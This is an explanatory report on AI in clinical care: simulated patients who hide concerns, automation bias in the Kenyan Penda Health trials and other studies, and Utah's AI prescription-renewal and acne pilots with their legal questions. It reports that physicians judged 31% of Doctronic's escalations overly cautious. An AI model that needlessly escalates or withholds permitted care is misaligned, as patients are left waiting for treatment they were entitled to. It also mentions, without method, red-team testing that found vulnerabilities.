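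Screening by the stated complaint fails when the patient's real concern is something else, as it was in the two Boston chats that the researchers had to exclude. Someone who books a visit for a sore throat may be worried about a sexually transmitted infection and too embarrassed to type it. *MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients who kept such fears, misconceptions and money worries to themselves until the questioning was good enough. In conversations of about eight turns, 159 clinicians recruited online brought out 56% of the hidden concerns, compared with 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.2. Allowing the two models up to 20 turns added two points at most. The clinicians also missed nearly half, so the problem isn't peculiar to AI. A small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, drew out 93% in longer conversations but correctly reported only 6% of the specific concerns,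 so a system can get a patient to talk and still fail to register the answer.

Some patients also arrive having already diagnosed themselves. Physicians who reviewed LLM replies for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found, for example, that when someone framed a question around lymphoma, the model discussed lymphoma without first asking about the symptoms more broadly. A system that does this can't recognise that the case is outside its scope.

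Some users give false information on purpose, for instance to obtain a drug. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured how much invented symptoms mislead a model, though its cases concerned diagnosis, not drug-seeking. Invented symptoms lowered the accuracy of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 19 to 31 percentage points. Accuracy fell less when patients only withheld facts. Models that asked more questions recovered some of the withheld information, but asking more did not correct the effect of invented symptoms.

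A confidence threshold gives little protection against patients who lie, because a consistent false story can look like a clear case. Luo and colleagues didn't test doctors, who can also be deceived. Better safeguards use information that doesn't come from the patient, such as a swab, an examination or a pharmacy's record of earlier prescriptions. Developers can also exclude commonly misused drugs, as in Utah's renewal pilot, where the AI isn't allowed to handle controlled substances. This means that an honest patient in severe pain has to wait for a clinician.

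## Whether a supervising clinician catches the system's mistakes

Escalation sends only some cases to a human. The other common safeguard has a clinician check every output before it takes effect, on the assumption that a trained person will notice bad advice and overrule it. But clinicians may accept wrong advice because a computer gave it, which researchers call automation bias, or ignore good advice and carry on with a worse plan.

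Suppose a system drafts 1,000 treatment plans and 50 of them contain a dangerous mistake. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes lets 5 through, while one who catches a third lets 33 through. If the weaker reviewer also turns 2% of the 950 good plans into dangerous ones, 52 patients end up with a dangerous plan, slightly more than the 50 with no review. The value of review therefore depends on how clinicians respond to AI advice.

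### What clinicians in Kenya did with the advice

The most detailed evidence from ordinary practice comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi that provide urgent and primary care day and night. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024 Penda added a button to its medical record that sent the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the officer could use or ignore.

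In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had pressed the button for the AI's advice. They had a safety concern about 37% of the officers' original notes, most often an inappropriate drug. The AI's advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of visits. Its mistakes included reading "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision.

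The reviewers then compared the notes from before and after the advice:

- In 917 visits (62%), the officer changed nothing in response to the AI.
- In 118 visits (8.0%), a change removed or reduced a risk in the original notes. The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully removed, but its results give 67 fully removed and 51 partly.
- In 115 visits (7.8%), the AI made a potentially harmful recommendation. The final record reflected 67 of these, 25 fully and 42 partly.
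- In 362 visits (25%), the officer kept a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given helpful advice.

The officers blocked 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, or 42%. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

That comparison probably makes the officers look worse than they were. When the researchers re-examined the 37 recommendations that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice meant ordering a test or rewriting the plan. Much of the gap may therefore come from officers sticking to their own plans. This doesn't make patients any safer, because an officer who gets the AI's approval for a wrong drug has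 less reason to reconsider it.

Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice, but the reviewers worked from records, and the study had no comparison group without the AI.

### The randomised trial in the same clinics

Penda later changed the tool so that it checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits, physicians who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Those errors were in the notes, so the next step was to find out whether patients did better.

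Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this in a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the AI and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer could use what they had learned from the AI in later visits without it.

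The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and family physicians judged each reported event.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI. The raw counts give a ratio of about 1.08, slightly against it, but the adjusted ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

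### Why the two results point in opposite directions

Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, but their table of patients suggests a reason. Because they randomised officers, the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as sicker patients, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse.

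An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 15 failures in 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 failures in 3,000 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 105 failures in 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) |

Treatment fails a quarter less often with the AI at each clinic but slightly more often overall, because most of the AI group went to the clinic that had sicker patients. The trial's statistical model avoids this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic as far as possible. It also allows for differences between officers, so one busy officer with many failures affects the result less than in the raw count.

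The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it doesn't establish a benefit because the interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The estimate is equivalent to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

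The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

### Better notes, the same antibiotics and unheeded alerts

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated officers' notes higher when the officers had the AI, with adjusted odds ratios of 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness.

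Antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever didn't change. The odds ratio for correct use was 0.86, with a wide interval from 0.48 to 1.55. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that prescribing antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained a habit for on-screen advice to change. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the AI, which cost 4 cents per patient to run. Officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics without prescribing them less often.

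The red alerts are the most direct evidence on how well officers used the advice. The panel examined 1,000 of them and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's response clinically unjustified in 716 cases. Since the advice was neutral or unsafe in only 82 cases, at least 634 of these responses were to sound advice. Officers in these clinics failed to act on good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

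Some of those officers may have had reasons they didn't write down, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. They are also busy, and Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She said she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time. One alert told her to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed.

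### Whether better notes mean better care

A Nigerian study is a reason for caution about the improvement in the notes. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received an LLM's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

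The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The on-site physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. But academic physicians who reviewed only the written notes for 59 of the patients found errors in fewer of the revised plans, a drop of 16 percentage points. For the same 59 patients, the on-site physicians' ratings improved by about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

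Most of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with untreated high blood pressure, and the academic reviewers may have been right to place more value on treating it. But reviewers can judge only what is in the record, and an LLM is good at making a record look complete. The Penda panel also worked from records, so its ratings may overstate how much the care itself improved.

Abaluck and colleagues also measured how well the health workers filtered the LLM's advice. The LLM suggested 3.8 changes to the health worker's plan per patient, and 53% of these would have brought it closer to the physician's plan. Health workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer and 34% of those that would have taken it further away, so they barely distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and the researchers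 used GPT-5 to classify the suggestions. Clinicians supervising an AI system in an American urgent care centre might also do better, because they have more training than community health workers.

### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Several experiments have tested doctors by planting errors in the advice they receive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

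Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averaged over six cases, only three of which contained flawed advice. If the flawed advice affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from physicians missing out on correct advice rather than being misled by flawed advice. To show that flawed advice is worse than none, a trial needs a third group of physicians working without AI.

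Experience helps clinicians catch the system's mistakes, but they still miss some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

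| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In one experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. The experiment predates the use of LLMs for this kind of work, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would soon lose its users' trust. A more accurate system might be harder to supervise because its reviewers would seldom see it fail.

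### Explanations and warnings

Developers often propose to fix automation bias by having the system explain its answer or cite its sources, so that the clinician can check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant any of the AI's errors.

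The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the AI was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, physicians abandoned that answer in 15 of 23 decisions where they thought a citation supported the AI, compared with 2 of 25 where they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions where a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer may simply have been harder.

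Explanations didn't fully protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study with written cases in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

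Warnings look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, averaged from the judgments of three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

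That is roughly half of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and can't be compared exactly. The warnings also came from other AI systems, which might share a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own and so fail to flag it.

### What an approving clinician sees

In the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics, the clinician wrote a plan and the AI commented on it. A service that wanted to save clinicians' time would instead have the AI draft a prescription and the clinician approve it. The clinician would then start from the AI's answer and might never form an independent opinion.

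The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to patients' questions. Some replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the physicians missed two thirds of these erroneous replies on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal adequately with each error.

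Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations, cites a study in which human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The researchers found that cardiologists usually spotted it, and that cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors. However, the 6.5% excludes any invented content the cardiologists missed.

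The difference probably lies in the kind of error. A doctor who knows the patient can spot a garbled drug name or an invented scan finding because it is on the page. A missing question or test is much harder to notice, as *For the record* also points out. This is a problem for supervised prescribing, because omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. A clinician who reads "strep throat, penicillin V, no known allergies" can't tell whether the system asked about allergies unless the draft includes the conversation.

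Time also limits what a reviewer can catch. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Someone who approves 300 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. A prescription is shorter than a note, but 96 seconds isn't long enough to read the patient's answers, check the record and think about what's missing. If 3% of the 300 drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches a third of the errors, as the physicians did with the patient messages, 6 of the 9 wrong prescriptions reach patients.

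There is little direct evidence on how hurry and tiredness affect whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with AI help. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake of their own. Time pressure didn't make them adopt the AI's wrong judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment read only 50 images each and the dermatology physicians answered 16 questions, so neither study shows how carefully doctors check cases after seeing hundreds in a day.

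### What a trial of AI with a clinician can't show

The trial in Kenya compared clinical officers using GPT-4o with clinical officers working without it. It did not test GPT-4o alone, which could have led to better or worse outcomes for patients than the trial found. Officers in the earlier review blocked 42% of the harmful recommendations, which would have gone ahead without them. Officers in the trial also disregarded much of the good advice in the red alerts, which an autonomous system would have acted on. The AI also depended on the officers' notes, and without an officer to question and examine the patient, it would have had nothing to check.

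Randomised trials with written cases have the same limitation, but some also test the AI alone. *AI Consilium* describes three of these. Two tested GPT-4 and led researchers to compare models with doctors directly. In the third, from 2026, doctors used the AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both approaches did better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

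Supporters of autonomous AI take this as evidence that the doctor adds nothing. That may be true for written cases, where the doctor has no patient to examine and no information that the AI lacks. Opponents point to the wrong advice that doctors do catch, and to real clinics, where someone has to examine the patient, for example by feeling the abdomen. Written cases can't settle the disagreement because they leave out the physical examination, where clinicians have the clearest advantage.

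The same problem affects any pilot that starts with physician approval and drops it later, as Utah's does. A low rate of harm in the supervised stage could mean that the system is safe or that the physicians caught its mistakes. The physicians' corrections help distinguish the two, but only if the physicians reviewed carefully, since a physician who approves everything records no corrections even when the system makes mistakes.

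A clinic can find out whether a low correction rate means the system makes few mistakes or the reviewers miss them by planting known errors among the drafts, as the experiments did, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 20, the low rate is good evidence that the system makes few mistakes. If they catch 6, it mostly shows that the reviewers aren't reading closely.

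## Prescribing without a doctor's approval: the Utah pilots and the law

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in deciding whether to renew a patient's prescription, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Since October 2026, a second company's AI has also been able to start patients on a drug. In both pilots, physicians approve every prescription at first, and the company can later drop that approval if the system does well. Neither pilot covers urgent care, but no other legal arrangement in the United States comes as close to replacing the prescribing clinician.

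### Who may prescribe

Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. States decide which practitioners qualify, and over the years they have added nurse practitioners, physician assistants and others to physicians and dentists. Prescribing opioids and other controlled substances also requires a federal registration. Software has no licence, so an AI that prescribed on its own authority would break state law and probably federal law.

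Utah uses a regulatory sandbox, a programme that relaxes a rule for one company for a limited time. In 2024 the state legislature set up the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces a rule must also sign any agreement to relax it. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision.

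The exact terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, this is the final version, which the parties signed in October 2025. It doesn't give the AI a licence. The division promises not to enforce certain rules, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement:

- The ban on practising without a licence, for the AI's renewals only.
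- Parts of the telehealth rules. For example, the AI doesn't have to keep a medical record that the patient can obtain.
- The rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, for a clinician who is the named prescriber on the AI's renewals but has no contact with the patient.

All other laws still apply, including federal law, privacy law and the patient's right to sue.

### A renewal, step by step

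Suppose a 58-year-old man in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the price of a renewal at $4. The agreement sets out what happens next:

1. **Disclosure.** The website tells him that he is dealing with an AI, how Doctronic will use his data and how to complain to the state. He has to acknowledge this before continuing.
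2. **Identity check.** He opens a free account and proves who he is through an outside identity service. This stops people from collecting several refills under several accounts.
3. **Proof of the prescription.** He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches his. If it can't, it ends the request and gives him an email address for support.
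4. **Prescription lookup.** Doctronic queries Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If his doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a physician.
5. **Questions.** The AI asks about the drug and how he takes it, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, other drugs and supplements, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and current symptoms.
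6. **Decision.** The AI compares his answers with clinical guidelines. It approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah if the answers conflict, the case is complicated or something looks unsafe.
7. **Pharmacy.** An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy he chose, with a label saying that it came from an AI. In the first phase, a physician has to approve it before it goes.

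He can ask for a human physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to one of Doctronic's.

The third and fourth steps are a real safeguard because, unlike the questions, they rely on evidence other than the patient's word. A patient may say that his blood pressure is fine without having measured it for a year. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a comment that the AI can't take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. The pharmacy records also contain no laboratory results. In its May *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) concedes that the records could miss new kidney disease or a recent pregnancy, either of which can make an old prescription dangerous.

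### Which drugs, and how many

The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The permitted drugs also exclude injectables and short courses of antibiotics, so the woman with strep throat could not get her penicillin this way.

Different reports put the list at 190, 191 or 192 drugs. The list attached to the agreement has 192 numbered entries, including some drugs sold without a prescription, such as ibuprofen, melatonin and vitamin E. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. That leaves 190 if nothing else has changed.

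The state's memorandum says that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is doubtful, because the same memorandum proposes requiring patients to have up-to-date laboratory results on file before the AI can keep renewing the blood thinner apixaban, and to have a blood test around the first refill of the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

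### Three phases of review

Under the agreement as signed, physicians check the AI's work in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Reports differ on the first number because the state changed it. The AI now moves to the second phase one group of drugs at a time, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the state has to approve each move. The change is sensible because, under the old rule, the AI could have moved to the second phase for blood thinners after reviews of 250 patients who mostly took cholesterol tablets. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the original list, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance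 instead of 250 patients' worth. Even so, 250 reviews without an error can't rule out a rare one.

The signed agreement lists the measures Doctronic has to report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. One measure is the share of requests the AI approves, which a company under pressure to show progress could raise by making the AI less careful.

### The first published data

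In May 2026, the state published data from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information on the rest, which then went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

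| | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither agreed | 22 |
| **AI escalated to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician called it overly cautious | 87 |

In the first phase, a physician can hold back the 22 renewals that neither reviewer accepted, but in the second phase those renewals would already have gone to the pharmacy.

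The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so nobody rechecked the 655 the first had approved. Doctronic's earlier study of 500 telehealth visits had the same flaw. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have overlooked a question it never asked.

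*Healthcare AI*, Utah's slides for its medical board, says that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That could be true, but testing it would require two physicians to review the same random sample of renewals independently. There is also no comparison group. The state's memorandum notes that in ordinary practice a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue with little individual review, so doctors might well do no better than the AI, but nobody has measured how often the refills approved this way are wrong.

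The 31% matters too, because every unnecessary escalation makes the patient wait. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state says it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients, but the physicians' earlier reviews would then be of a more cautious system than the one in use.

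There is little other evidence. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its AI and physicians disagreed. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. It has since begun an independent review, which matters more than the company's own percentages.

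### The medical board's call for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The signatories argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects and new interactions, and that patients who skip this could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

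The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was already operating "at the standard of care" because medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, the AI escalated complicated cases, and a physician was approving every renewal. It also objected that the board had not agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Physicians did approve every renewal in the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would happen once they stopped.

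The state has since made concessions. In a May memorandum, it proposed removing flecainide and having the AI ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, other drugs and planned surgery before every refill. Any "yes" would go to a physician. The office also considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record, but chose to have Doctronic recommend this and record why patients decline. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule would exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. A working group of the board now reviews new proposals with the office, and the state's slides mention about 40 proposals.

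Doctors' groups still oppose the later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. It wants independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies refills. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March article in which Stanford's Michelle Mello objects that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups, and that automatic renewals could remove this prompt. The agreement reduces this problem by limiting the number of refills before the patient has to see a clinician.

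The best argument for the pilot is that running out of medication also harms people. The state cites an estimate that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Even if that is right, an expired prescription is only one such difficulty, and Pavelle mentions cost as another.

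### Why starting a drug is different from renewing one

When a patient renews a drug, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug and dose, and the patient has usually taken it for months without a serious reaction. The remaining question is whether anything has changed. US pharmacists already make a limited version of this decision. In Utah, they can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without asking the prescriber, up to a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed.

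A new prescription also requires all the earlier decisions. For the woman with the sore throat, the system would have to rule out an abscess, work out whether she has strep, ask about penicillin and choose a drug, with no previous prescription to check her account against. A mistake could also harm her sooner, since an abscess can become dangerous within days.

Renewals are harder in one respect because, according to the state's memorandum, a patient's past records matter most in long-term illness, where the right dose depends on how kidney function or blood pressure has changed over time. Urgent care clinicians often lack such records also, but they can examine the patient. Good results on renewals would therefore be little evidence of whether an AI could treat a new sore throat, which depends on different information.

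### Nolla Health's acne pilot

Nolla Health's pilot is the first in the United States in which an AI issues initial prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that adults in Utah can use the company's app to get acne creams and gels without an office visit. The AI uses structured answers and photographs of the face, and can choose only from treatments Nolla has approved in advance. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

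The drugs include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin. The AI can't prescribe tablets, and it turns away or escalates anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or impaired organ function. With these limits, acne is an unusually safe condition to start with, because it is visible in a photograph and changes slowly, and the wrong cream will rarely do lasting harm. Very few urgent care complaints have all three features. The state says its pilots have so far excluded emergency and acute care.

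The two public accounts of how physicians will review the AI's prescriptions don't match.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | The state's FAQ, for pilots of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, with daily reviews afterwards | Weekly reviews afterwards |
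| 3 | Weekly reviews of a sample | Monthly reviews of at least 10% |

Before the first stage can end, the state also requires that physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and that the AI has never treated someone it should have turned away. A stage limited to 100 patients could produce hundreds of cases only if most of them got several prescriptions. Even so, a published pass mark is a clear improvement on Doctronic's original agreement. A severe injury must also be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving everything.

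Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, already above the pass mark. Agreement is a weak test here, because a clinician would find most creams on a short list acceptable for mild acne.

### Medical practice or medical device

In the United States, the states regulate people who practise medicine, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. An AI that prescribes could fall under either. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Doctronic's executives say they consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the state. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts quoted in the story think the company needs it.

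Congress has exempted some software from the device rules. Decision support is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It advises a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the reasons for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

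In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of several options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps developers of tools that advise clinicians, such as the one in the Kenyan clinics.

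The change doesn't help software that advises patients directly, which still fails the third condition. Doctronic's service deals with the patient, and after the first phase no professional has to check a renewal before it goes out. Nolla's system also analyses photographs of skin, which probably fails the first condition. So neither system seems to qualify for the exemption. Whether they are devices also depends on what they are intended to do, and the FDA can choose not to act even when its rules apply.

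The FDA has not publicly acted against either pilot. In July 2026, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones, so it is still unsettled whether Nolla's AI is a device and whether it needed FDA review.

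Utah's legal position has a weak point. The state says that a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, which helps to satisfy the federal rule that only a licensed practitioner can prescribe. But if the physician is the prescriber, the AI looks like a tool the physician uses, which the FDA would normally regulate. If the AI is the one practising medicine, the FDA has a weaker claim to regulate it, but then the prescriber has no licence. A court might find a position that avoids both problems, but none seems to have had to yet.

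### Who is responsible when the AI gets it wrong

If a woman taking apixaban develops a stomach ulcer, and the AI misses the warning signs and renews the drug, she could bleed badly. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, gave the Associated Press a similar example of what worries him.

A patient harmed by Doctronic's AI could sue the company. Doctronic's agreement with the state makes it fully responsible for monitoring the AI and preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed. But the company's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the state called for both terms to be removed because the AI was in effect exercising clinical judgment. The state now says companies in the sandbox can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that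 covers the AI or set aside their own funds. The original agreement didn't mention insurance, but Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says the programme has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

The physician's position is less clear. The state's FAQ says licensed professionals are responsible for what the AI does and their licensing standards are "untouched". Under the signed agreement, however, the state won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. The woman could still sue that physician, who might reply that they never saw her case. A court would then have to decide whether to judge the AI as it would a careless doctor or a defective product, and the two claims require different proof.

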